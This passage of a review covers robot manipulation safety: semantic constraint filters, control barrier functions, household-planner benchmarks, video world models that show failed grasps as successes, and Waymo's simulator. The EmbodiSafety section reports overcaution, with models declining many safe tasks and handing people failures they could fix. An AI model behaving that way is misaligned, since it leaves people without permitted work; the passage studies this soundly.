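| | What predicts the outcome | Time per check | What it needs from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
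| Safe-Guard | The policy's own video network | 32 ms | A video network that accepts given movements |
| ContactGuard | A separate latent world model | About 22 ms | The planned movements |
| SAFE | Nothing | Under 1 ms | Its internal features |
| FOREWARN | A separate latent world model | 3.7 s for six plans | Several plans to choose from |

FOREWARN's world model accounts for 0.1 s of the 3.7 s needed for each decision, and the vision-language model takes the rest. Each plan covers about 4.3 s of motion, so a robot that waited for every decision would stand still almost half the time. That delay may be acceptable before picking up a cup, but it is too long for reacting to a hand that suddenly appears in the arm's path.

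## A cup of water over a laptop: hazards that need common knowledge

A robot can avoid pausing for a slow language model by consulting it before moving. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model list what could go wrong with the objects on a table, then turned the list into limits that a controller enforces 45 times a second. In their main example, an arm can safely carry a cup of water until the cup's path crosses over a laptop. A collision check misses this hazard because the space above the laptop is empty.

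A collision check treats a cup of water like a dry sponge of the same size, which can pass over a laptop without harm. Even if the sensors measure everything correctly and the world model predicts exactly where the cup will go, the loop fails at the judging step, which has no rule against moving a cup of water over a laptop.

### From a map to a list of rules

The system starts by building a labelled 3D map from 50 to 200 pictures taken with a camera that also measures depth. One network outlines the objects in each picture, and another converts each outline into numbers that software can compare with words. The system then gives each object the best-matching label from a fixed list of categories, even if nothing on the list fits well. If it labelled a closed laptop "tray", every later step would treat the laptop as a tray.

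The system then asks GPT-4o about each object on the map in combination with the object in the gripper. The answers cover three things:

- **Position.** Which places the gripper must avoid, using 12 relations such as above, under and around.
- **Caution.** Whether the arm should approach the object more slowly.
- **Rotation.** Whether the gripper has to keep what it holds upright.

A robot arm carrying a cup of water near a laptop must keep the cup upright, approach the laptop cautiously and stay out of the space above it.

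How GPT-4o is prompted makes a large difference. Brunke and colleagues wrote down just over 50 correct constraints and compared GPT-4o's answers with them. When a single prompt asked for all the constraints, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of those it listed were correct. With a separate prompt for each possible constraint, it found 99%, and 60% of its list was correct. For every 100 real constraints, the single prompt would add about 190 needless ones, and the separate prompts about 66. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the 99% is probably optimistic.

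The software turns each position rule into a shape on the map. For "above", it copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The result is a forbidden column of space over the laptop.

The system relies on the language model's general knowledge that water can spill, and it doesn't predict whether the water in a particular cup will. The column is therefore the same for a full cup and an almost empty one, as long as both are labeled "cup of water".

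### Control barrier functions

To keep the gripper out of the column, the controller uses a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller allows only movements that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at the boundary and grows with $h$, so $h$ may fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, more slowly when it is near, and not at all at the boundary.

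Suppose the cup moves in a straight line towards the column, $h$ is the remaining distance and $\alpha(h)$ is $2h$ per second. The speed limit is then twice the remaining distance per second. If the language model's output indicates that caution is needed, the controller could use a quarter of that limit.

| Distance to the column | Highest speed allowed | With caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
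| 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

An operator who pushes the cup towards the laptop at 0.3 m/s notices nothing until the cup is 0.15 m away, where the speed limit drops to 0.3 m/s. One second later the cup is 2 cm from the column and moving at 4 cm/s. It keeps getting closer but never crosses the boundary. Brunke and colleagues used $h^2$ for $\alpha$ and, to demonstrate more cautious behaviour, a quarter of $h^2$. The filter that corrected the arm's grip on the bag of sweets also limited how much of the safety margin one action could use up.

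Distance works as a barrier function here because Brunke and colleagues assume the controller sets joint speeds directly, so the arm can always stop. A machine that can't stop, like the simulated car without brakes, needs a different function, such as the value function from reachability analysis.

With several limits in force, the controller looks for the joint velocities $u$ closest to the commanded ones $u_{\text{cmd}}$:

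$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh_i}{dt} \geq -\alpha_i(h_i) \ \text{for every limit } i$$

The limits cover the forbidden columns, collisions with objects or between parts of the arm, and the range of the arm's joints. If the operator pushes the cup diagonally towards the laptop, the controller reduces only the part of the movement that would take the cup into the forbidden column, and the cup slides along the column's edge. Keeping the cup upright is a softer requirement. The controller adds a penalty for tilting to the quantity it minimises, so it can still tilt the cup slightly when the limits leave no better option.

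### What the semantic filter prevented

Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 remote-controlled movements with each of three setups and measured what fraction of the time the arm broke any limit. The table shows four of the eight combinations they tested.

| Objects on the table | In the gripper | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
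| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge and for the cup near the balloons, because these combinations involve no semantic hazard. It made almost no difference with a lit candle near balloons.

The zeros in the last column show that the controller enforces the rules it receives, but not that the rules were complete, because the same rules define what counts as a violation. If GPT-4o had left the laptop out of the rules, holding a cup of water above it would have counted as safe.

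The filter also worked with policies that had learned their movements from demonstrations. In a real kitchen, it kept a robot arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. But the method assumes that only the robot moves things after the cameras have mapped the scene, so a phone that somebody puts down later has no column above it.

### Planners that write the whole task

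Language models can also plan whole tasks for a robot. The planner receives an instruction such as "make coffee", a description or pictures of the room, and a list of possible actions, then writes the steps for other software to carry out. A plan can be dangerous even if each movement is harmless. For example, a plan to heat a slice of potato may have all the correct steps but be dangerous because somebody has left a metal spoon in the microwave.

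Some safety tests for these planners check whether they refuse dangerous requests. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has 750 tasks for a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. Most of the hazardous tasks ask for the harm more or less openly, as in "Break the Vase", and the planner shows it has noticed the danger by refusing. The 300 safe tasks show whether a planner is careful or just can't plan. Of nine planners running on GPT-4, the most cautious refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Another, CoELA, refused none of them but caused the harm in only 16%, apparently because it seldom managed to carry out a plan.

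Refusing doesn't help when the request is harmless and the danger arises during the task. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 household tasks with 388 such hazards. In one task, the robot must put an apple on a plate inside a closed cabinet. It can see that the plate is dirty only after it opens the cabinet, and it should then clean the plate and carry on. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), filters that block dangerous instructions do poorly on such tasks because they stop the work instead of removing the hazard.

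Lu and colleagues attach each hazard to a step in order to score these tasks. Some precautions must come before the step, such as cleaning a dirty plate before putting an apple on it, and others must come after, such as turning off a stove the robot has turned on. A test of only the final state would pass a plan that puts the apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

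*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version of ASIMOV, a set of questions and answers based on images and written scenarios, some drawn from real injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of a model's safety judgements that agree with people's. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the second version, which tests models on hazards such as lifting a box that may be too heavy or handing a child hot coffee. This version also covers how severe an injury might be and what an action would lead to, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

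A correct answer to such a question doesn't show what the model would do while running a robot. The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to showing this. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, which are the requests that pass between the model and the policy that moves the robot. It also tests whether the model recognizes impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

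Google DeepMind released its current planning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, at the same time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than the previous version and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed work only when the area was clear. Both announcements leave the ASIMOV-Agentic results to a separate technical report. Hansen and Xu do give a score for judging from video how much of a task is finished, a skill that precautions depend on. The model picked the right one of five stages 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

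In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use these models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory arm would still need its distance formula.

### The newest scores

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested more recent models in November 2026. Their benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. The model must choose whether to continue, continue under constraints, refuse or ask a question. In the image-sequence tasks, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer is completely right only if the model chooses the right response, identifies any danger and proposes a workable next step.

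| | Claude Opus 5.5, single images | GPT-6 Astra, single images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | 72.6% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Completely right | 56.1% | 55.8% | 61.5% | 57.2% |
| Harmful requests it agreed to carry out | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Safe tasks it didn't simply carry out | 49.2% | 41.7% | 42.1% | 26.3% |

In this test, the best models now hardly ever accept an openly harmful request. Their main weakness is too much caution. Claude Opus 5.5 held back on almost half of the safe tasks with a single image, and it handed a person 22.2% of the failures it could have fixed itself. Training on safety examples can make this worse. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, its share of completely right answers on the sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of fixable failures it handed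 over rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

The scenes come from a video generator, and another language model grades the answers, though it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time. Models can also work out some answers from a task's wording alone. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image tasks completely right with the image and 32.3% without it.

### Knowing a danger and avoiding it

Models recognise dangers much more reliably when asked about them. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tested models both ways in simulated homes, giving each an exact written description of the scene so that perception errors couldn't affect the results. In the first test, models judged a single action, such as wiping a stove burner, which is safe if the burner is cold and dangerous if it is hot. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also flagged nearly a quarter of the safe ones. In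 the second test, models wrote whole plans in homes with an average of 12 potential hazards. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks but only 36% safely.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, because one mistake makes the whole plan unsafe. If a plan has to avoid 12 hazards and the model avoids each with a probability of 99.2%, independently of the others, the share of safe plans is

$$0.992^{12} \approx 91\%$$

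Only 37% of Gemini's plans were free of hazards, whether or not they completed the task. That corresponds to avoiding each hazard about 92% of the time. So the model missed hazards roughly ten times as often when planning as when judging single actions.

Farag and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by giving Gemini written safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, then asking it to look for hazards in its draft plan and revise the draft. The share of plans without hazards rose to 85%, which corresponds to avoiding each hazard 98.6% of the time, and the share of tasks completed safely rose to 78%. However, the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, so Gemini had been told roughly what to look for. Most of its remaining unsafe plans left a hazard at the end, which in this test could be a stove left on or an open fridge.

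The same prompts help some models more than others. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model on single actions, but it never completed more than about 31% of the tasks safely. When GPT-5 mini had to revise its plans, the plans had fewer hazards, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 80% to 61%.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 by giving the planner more and more help.

| Safety instructions | GPT-4o: finished | GPT-4o: finished safely | Gemini 2.5 Pro: finished | Gemini 2.5 Pro: finished safely |
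|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general reminder | 81% | 34% | 79% | 43% |
| List the hazards first, then plan | 54% | 34% | 75% | 53% |
| The exact precautions to take | 76% | 68% | 66% | 59% |

The last row suggests that the models could carry out most of the precautions a task needed once those had been identified. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recognizing the hazard.

But a model can notice a hazard and still handle it badly. In the *EmbodiSafety* sequences that called for constraints, when GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the danger, its proposed handling was still inadequate 27.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 20.2%. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an agent that mentions the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but ignores them in its plans.

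### What a scene description or a prediction adds

A planner might avoid more hazards if it were given a scene graph, which lists the objects in a room with their properties and relations, or a prediction of its plan's outcome. Few studies compare planners with and without this information, and their results are mixed.

Lu and colleagues tried three additions to the camera images. Boxes around the visible objects raised the share of hazards that Gemini 2.5 Pro named in advance from 47.8% to 65.7%. Captions that the models wrote themselves didn't help, probably because they left out important spatial details. A correct written description of the starting scene made safe completion much more common, but they suspect that it gave away answers, since a planner that reads about "a plate covered with stains" doesn't have to notice the stains in the image.

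A planner needs a good state estimate, but it also has to use it. In *CAPSafe*, every model had a complete and correct scene description, yet without further prompting even the best finished only 36% of the tasks safely. Cui and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3.5-35B judged the progress of a task almost as accurately as GPT-6 Astra (60.4% against 63.9%) but gave less than half as many completely right answers. The quality of the estimate still matters, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 57.4% to 43.1% when it saw only the latest image of each sequence.

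Predicted outcomes clearly helped the vision-language model in FOREWARN, the system that chooses among six plans for picking up a cup. One reason a language model would need such help, according to *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is that words are a poor way to describe how a gripper touches a piece of cloth. But FOREWARN's plans last only a few seconds, so the result may not carry over to longer tasks such as cooking a meal.

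A second language model is an easier check to add. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect each step before the robot carried it out and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. The check didn't clearly improve the planners' safety without also making them worse at planning.

None of these studies adds a physical simulator to a household planner and measures the difference. JPL could run Claude's route for the Mars rover through a simulator before sending it, but a simulator for a home would have to represent very different kinds of harm. AI2-THOR, the simulated home used in *SafeAgentBench*, has no "wet" state. It could show a robot tipping a cup over a laptop without showing any damage, so a planner that relied on it would treat the action as harmless.

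### The rules that nobody listed

Critics can object that a language model supplies plausible rules without showing what it has missed. The high scores don't answer this objection, because researchers measure them against their own lists, and a model loses no points for missing a hazard that nobody thought of. GPT-4o's 99% refers to constraints that Brunke and colleagues had thought of. Lu and colleagues removed hazards that were extremely rare or hard to simulate, and Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their 41 causes of harm may leave out rare ones.

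But rules written by hand miss even more. If a map can use 200 labels and a filter knows 12 spatial relations, there are 200 × 200 × 12 = 480,000 possible rules of the form "don't hold this above that". No engineer will go through them all, but a language model can answer for any pair of objects that turns up. The two approaches can also be combined. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* tests sets of written rules that engineers put in a model's prompt. Automatically revising one generated set raised its agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, which still leaves about one judgement in five wrong.

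The reply is plausible, but none of these studies compares the two kinds of rules on hazards that neither list's author had in mind. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, which is estimating how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose people list 50 real hazards in a kitchen, a language model lists 60, and 40 appear on both lists. People then found two thirds of the model's hazards. If they also found two thirds of all hazards, the total is

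$$\frac{50 \times 60}{40} = 75$$

The two lists together contain 70 hazards, so about five are on neither if the lists are independent. But a language model learns from what people have written, so it probably misses many of the same hazards that people do, and the true number would then be higher.

The effect of a missing rule depends on what else protects the robot. In Brunke and colleagues' filter, the language model can only add limits to an ordinary collision check. If it omits a rule about the laptop, the arm is as safe as it would have been with the collision check alone, provided nobody has come to rely on the extra rules. A planner without a separate filter lacks this protection, because the same language model that fails to identify the spoon in the microwave as a hazard also generates the step that switches the microwave on.

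## Failed grasps that video world models show as successes

To avoid dropping a glass, a robot needs to know that a drop is dangerous and also foresee when its actions would cause one. It can do this with a video world model, which generates a video of the predicted result of a sequence of commands. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared videos from seven of these models with recordings of what happened. In one case, a robot's gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit. A safety check based on that video would miss the failure. If the robot had been reaching for a full glass, the same kind of error could hide a spill.

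### Replaying real commands

The test uses 335 recordings of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which about 40% fail. Each model receives the first picture and all the commands or hand movements, but none of the later pictures. Duan and colleagues score mainly three things:

- **Outcome.** A vision-language model checks the predicted picture at the end of each attempt against statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper".
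- **Position.** The arm and the objects should be where they were in the recording.
- **Appearance.** The arm and the objects should also look right.

When people compared pairs of generated videos, they agreed with the scores 88–93% of the time. The table gives results out of 100 for one robot, the AgiBot G2.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole recording |
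|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

A model that showed every attempt succeeding would get roughly 60% of the outcomes right, and four of the five models scored below that even in the first 30 seconds. The comparison is rough because one attempt can have several statements and models also lose points for garbled pictures.

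The models predict the arm much better than the object it handles. Duan and colleagues tested the Nano version of Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA presents as a general-purpose backbone for robots. In the first 30 seconds, it scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the position of the object. All the other models had the same weakness. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's motion depends on contact and friction, which the model has to infer.

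A wrong prediction can therefore look convincing when the arm's motion is accurate. In one drawer recording, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, with a position score of 80.8. But the outcome score was 0, because the real robot closed all the drawers and the predicted video left one open. Here the model showed a failure where the robot had succeeded, the opposite of its error with the fruit.

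Accuracy also falls as the video gets longer, because the model generates each new segment from its own earlier predictions. GE-Sim 2.0's average score fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over two minutes, and the other models' scores ended between 26.7 and 35.1. Cosmos 3 was second best up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it by 70 seconds, so relying on a short test can lead to choosing the wrong model for a long task.

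GE-Sim 2.0 may lead because it receives commands as maps that mark the gripper's position in the image. But its underlying network had also trained on an earlier AgiBot robot, which may have helped. On a different robot, its lead over the next best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

### Why a miss can look like a catch

The training data probably causes false successes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards successes, with few failures or movements that miss their target. This bias makes sense because people usually record demonstrations to teach a robot how to do a task.

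Suppose that 95% of the grasps in the training data succeeded, and that a gripper which looks slightly off-centre is five times as common in failed grasps as in successful ones. The odds that a grasp with an off-centre gripper succeeds are then 95 to 25, a 79% chance. Given an off-centre gripper, a model that learned these proportions perfectly would show the fruit being lifted in about four of five videos. If 40% of the training grasps had failed, the odds would be 60 to 200, and the model would show a lift in fewer than one in four.

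Duan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. About 20% of the attempts in their training recordings for the AgiBot robot failed, so including some failures in the data isn't enough to solve the problem.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its method, CureWM, alters the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts and runs them to see which fail. On a real arm, a model trained further on successes alone made 90% of failures look like successes, measured by distance between latent states. When the training data also included the failures confirmed by these runs, the figure was 33%, though the two figures come from separate evaluations.

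The kind of failure mattered too. The values predicted for successes and failures differed by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, but by only 0.014 with the same number of failures collected by running a policy. An altered demonstration resembles a successful one except for the action, which probably makes it easier for the model to learn what the action changed. This gap is an important check because counting false successes alone would not expose a model that always predicted failure.

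Training on simulated failures can also help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found that it improved a video world model's predictions on videos of real failures. They also found that a model learns how objects respond from failed contacts, but learns that a held object stays held from successful grasps, which a dataset of failures alone would lack.

### Predicting and preventing the errors

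Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use the term hallucination for predictions that look plausible but depart from reality. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to arcade games, and found three kinds:

- The encoder misreads the scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
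- The prediction ignores the action. If swapping in actions from other recordings barely changes the prediction error, the model has this fault.
- The prediction becomes physically impossible, as when the ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

The missed fruit example seems closest to ignoring the action, although a video can follow the arm commands and still show the wrong result.

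Hansen and Wang found that hallucinations were most common where training data were sparse. They also found three warning signs that need no labels: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and back, how unsteady the prediction is while the model removes noise from it, and how much predictions from different random noise disagree. On 9,000 sequences kept out of training, each sign had a correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error.

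That result may not hold for a missed fruit. Hansen and Wang measured the error over the whole picture, where a small fruit takes up few pixels. A model trained almost entirely on successful grasps could also generate a lifted fruit from every noise sample. Its predictions would then agree, like the ensemble's on the slippery patch.

To test prevention, Hansen and Wang trained the model further on ten new tasks, with 50 recordings of each. A planner then used the model to control the simulated machines.

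| New training recordings | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random movements | 0.228 |
| Movements chosen because a warning sign was high | 0.325 |
| Expert demonstrations | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Adding recordings of random movements made planning worse than adding none. The planner had only three runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Hansen and Wang call hallucination inherently a problem of data coverage, but their evidence comes from simulated tasks and a fairly small model. They leave open whether the findings hold for real robots with noisy sensors and an incomplete view.

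### Comparing the predicted future with the real one

After a robot acts, it can compare its prediction with what its cameras show. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this comparison separates successes from failures for two world-action models in simulation. A classifier based on how closely the prediction matched the outcome ranked a successful run above a failed one 77% of the time with one model and 88% with the other.

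These figures leave out tasks, such as turning on a tap, in which failed runs matched their predictions better than successful ones did. When the robot gets stuck, the scene stops changing, and a still scene is easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. A robot that stands idle in front of the tap can therefore get an excellent score for consistency, so a monitor would also need to measure whether anything is moving.

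The comparison comes too late to prevent the first mistake, so Ruan and colleagues also tried a version that works before the robot acts. The model predicts several futures, and the robot follows the one closest to their consensus. This raised the average success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. This version can't help if all the predicted futures contain the same false success.

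### Testing robot policies in generated video

A model with such errors can still help compare policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The policy receives generated pictures of four camera views and issues commands, and Veo generates the next pictures. People then judge whether the robot in the video succeeded.

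The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones. But Veo's predicted rates were too low overall, probably in part because it has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

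The team also used an image editor to change the starting scenes, for example by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator ranked the kinds of change by difficulty almost correctly, and predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. To measure the ranking error, the team found, for each kind of change, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other kind that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points.

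The same method can test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The policy moved the gripper to the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

Those tests show that the simulator can find real dangers, but the team doesn't report how many it missed. Each simulated run also lasts only eight seconds. Even a correct ranking of policies doesn't show that any of them is safe. If one policy injures somebody once in 100 runs and another once in 1,000, a simulator can rank them correctly, but both are far too dangerous to use.

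### How planning magnifies errors

The Veo simulator is used to compare a few finished policies, but a planner may compare hundreds of actions before each movement, so it is likely to choose one that the model overrates.

 

Suppose a planner compares 100 actions that each carry a 10% risk of harm. The model's risk estimates are correct on average, but each has a typical error of 3 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average about 2.5 typical errors below the mean, so the action that looks safest appears to carry a risk of

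$$10\% - 2.5 \times 3\% = 2.5\%$$

Its true risk is still 10%. The more actions the planner compares, the safer its choice looks:

| Actions compared | Predicted risk of the chosen action | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

A safety filter that uses the same estimates gives little protection. If it rejects every action with a predicted risk above 5%, it stops about 95% of these actions when they arrive one at a time. But among 100 candidates, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets through, and the planner will pick it.

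In practice, some actions are safer than others, so comparing them helps somewhat. If the true risks varied as much as the errors in estimating them, about half of the apparent improvement would be real.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that use latent world models. With the standard planner, longer planning made the model more confident and the plan worse. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Scores based on the predicted states couldn't separate the bad plans from the good ones, because the planner had optimised those states to look successful.

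One remedy is to retrain the model on the kinds of action the planner tends to choose. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this repeatedly with corrected versions of the planner's trajectories. Another remedy is to check the chosen action with a second model. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's, its estimate of the risk in the example would average 10%, because the planner didn't use that model to choose the action. But two models trained on the same successful demonstrations would probably share many errors.

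### LeCun's guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, proposed an architecture in which planning itself provides the safety. In slides for a 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) describes a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. Besides the cost of not completing the task, it has guardrail costs for dangerous states. With $\hat{s}_t$ as the predicted state at step $t$, the rule is roughly

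$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \left[C(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(\hat{s}_t)\right]$$

The task cost $C$ applies to the final state, and the guardrail cost $G$ applies to every state along the way. A plan that puts a cup in the right place but knocks over a vase on the way therefore has a high cost. LeCun points out that this is model predictive control, an established engineering method.

LeCun (2024) argues that such systems would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

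LeCun also wants the system to predict latent states instead of pictures, because an abstract prediction can leave out details that a video generator has to draw, such as the leaves on a tree. Few of the leaves matter for the task, and nobody can predict exactly how they will move.

### V-JEPA 2 as a working example

Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) built a planner of this kind in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having a network predict the latent description of the hidden parts. They then trained a second network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how an action changes the latent state. These recordings included failures, and nobody had labelled which attempts succeeded.

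To move an arm, the planner receives a picture of the goal. It samples 800 actions, predicts the latent state that would follow each one, and keeps the actions whose predicted states are closest to the goal's. It then samples new actions near the best ones and repeats this ten times, before carrying out the resulting action and taking a new picture. Assran and colleagues compared this planner with one based on an earlier version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, in a lab that appeared in neither model's robot data.

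| | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

Abstract prediction clearly made planning faster. How much it improved accuracy is less certain, because the V-JEPA 2 planner compared ten times as many actions and the two models were trained differently. The robot needed pictures of intermediate goals for the longer tasks, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

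V-JEPA 2 doesn't test LeCun's safety claim, because its planner minimises only the distance to the goal picture and has no guardrail cost. The closest thing to a guardrail is a limit of about 13 cm on each movement, which the researchers added because larger movements were unlike most of the training data.

### Which errors the proposal would remove

Predicting latent states removes errors that affect only the look of a video, such as a blurred towel. Language-model planners sometimes name a hazard and then ignore it in the plan. Guardrail costs would help with this too, because LeCun's design puts every plan through the same cost calculation. But if the costs are added together, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail, so engineers would have to give the guardrail a very high weight or treat it as a strict limit.

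A false success would still get past a guardrail against dropping things, because the guardrail adds no penalty if the model predicts the latent state for "fruit in the gripper" after a miss. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucinations in a latent world model for simulated navigation. By the 17th step of one rollout, the predicted agent had drifted to a part of the maze the real agent never visited. The latent state still looked ordinary, and the researchers had to turn it into a picture to see the mistake. Their detector ranked a hallucinated prediction as more suspicious than a correct one up to 80% of the time.

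Leaving out detail can also introduce errors. In the ball-and-block maze, an encoder from the same family as V-JEPA 2 discarded the block's position. A guardrail cost cannot respond to an object missing from the latent state, and no cost will respond to a danger that nobody wrote one for.

The planner would also exploit errors in the guardrail costs, since it searches for plans with a low total cost. Faster prediction could make this worse by letting the planner compare more plans. As one defence, LeCun's slides suggest predicting a range of plausible outcomes and planning for the worst. This would help if at least one of those outcomes showed the gripper missing the fruit.

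Replanning after each action limits the damage from some of these errors. If the gripper misses the fruit, the next camera picture shows that the gripper is empty, and the robot can try again. But if the gripper drops a glass, the next picture comes too late to prevent the fall.

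## Robotaxis and flooded roads: rare events in simulation and in traffic

Video world models can also generate situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. In February 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, presented one that can simulate a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded street. On 20 April one of its cars in San Antonio detected floodwater, slowed down and drove into it, and the flood swept the car away. Nobody was inside, but Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles.

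### Simulating what the fleet has never seen

The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. According to Waymo, most self-driving simulation models learn only from a company's own drives, which limits them to what its cars have encountered. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate lidar readings as well as camera images, since ordinary videos contain no lidar data.

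As in the Veo simulator for robot policies, the model and the software being tested take turns, here with lidar readings as well as pictures. Engineers can control the scene in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** The simulated car can depart from what a real car did in a recording, for example by driving on where the real one gave way.
- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
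- **Text.** A written prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene.

The first kind of control is difficult for simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive, because their images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route. A generative model fills in the missing views with invented images.

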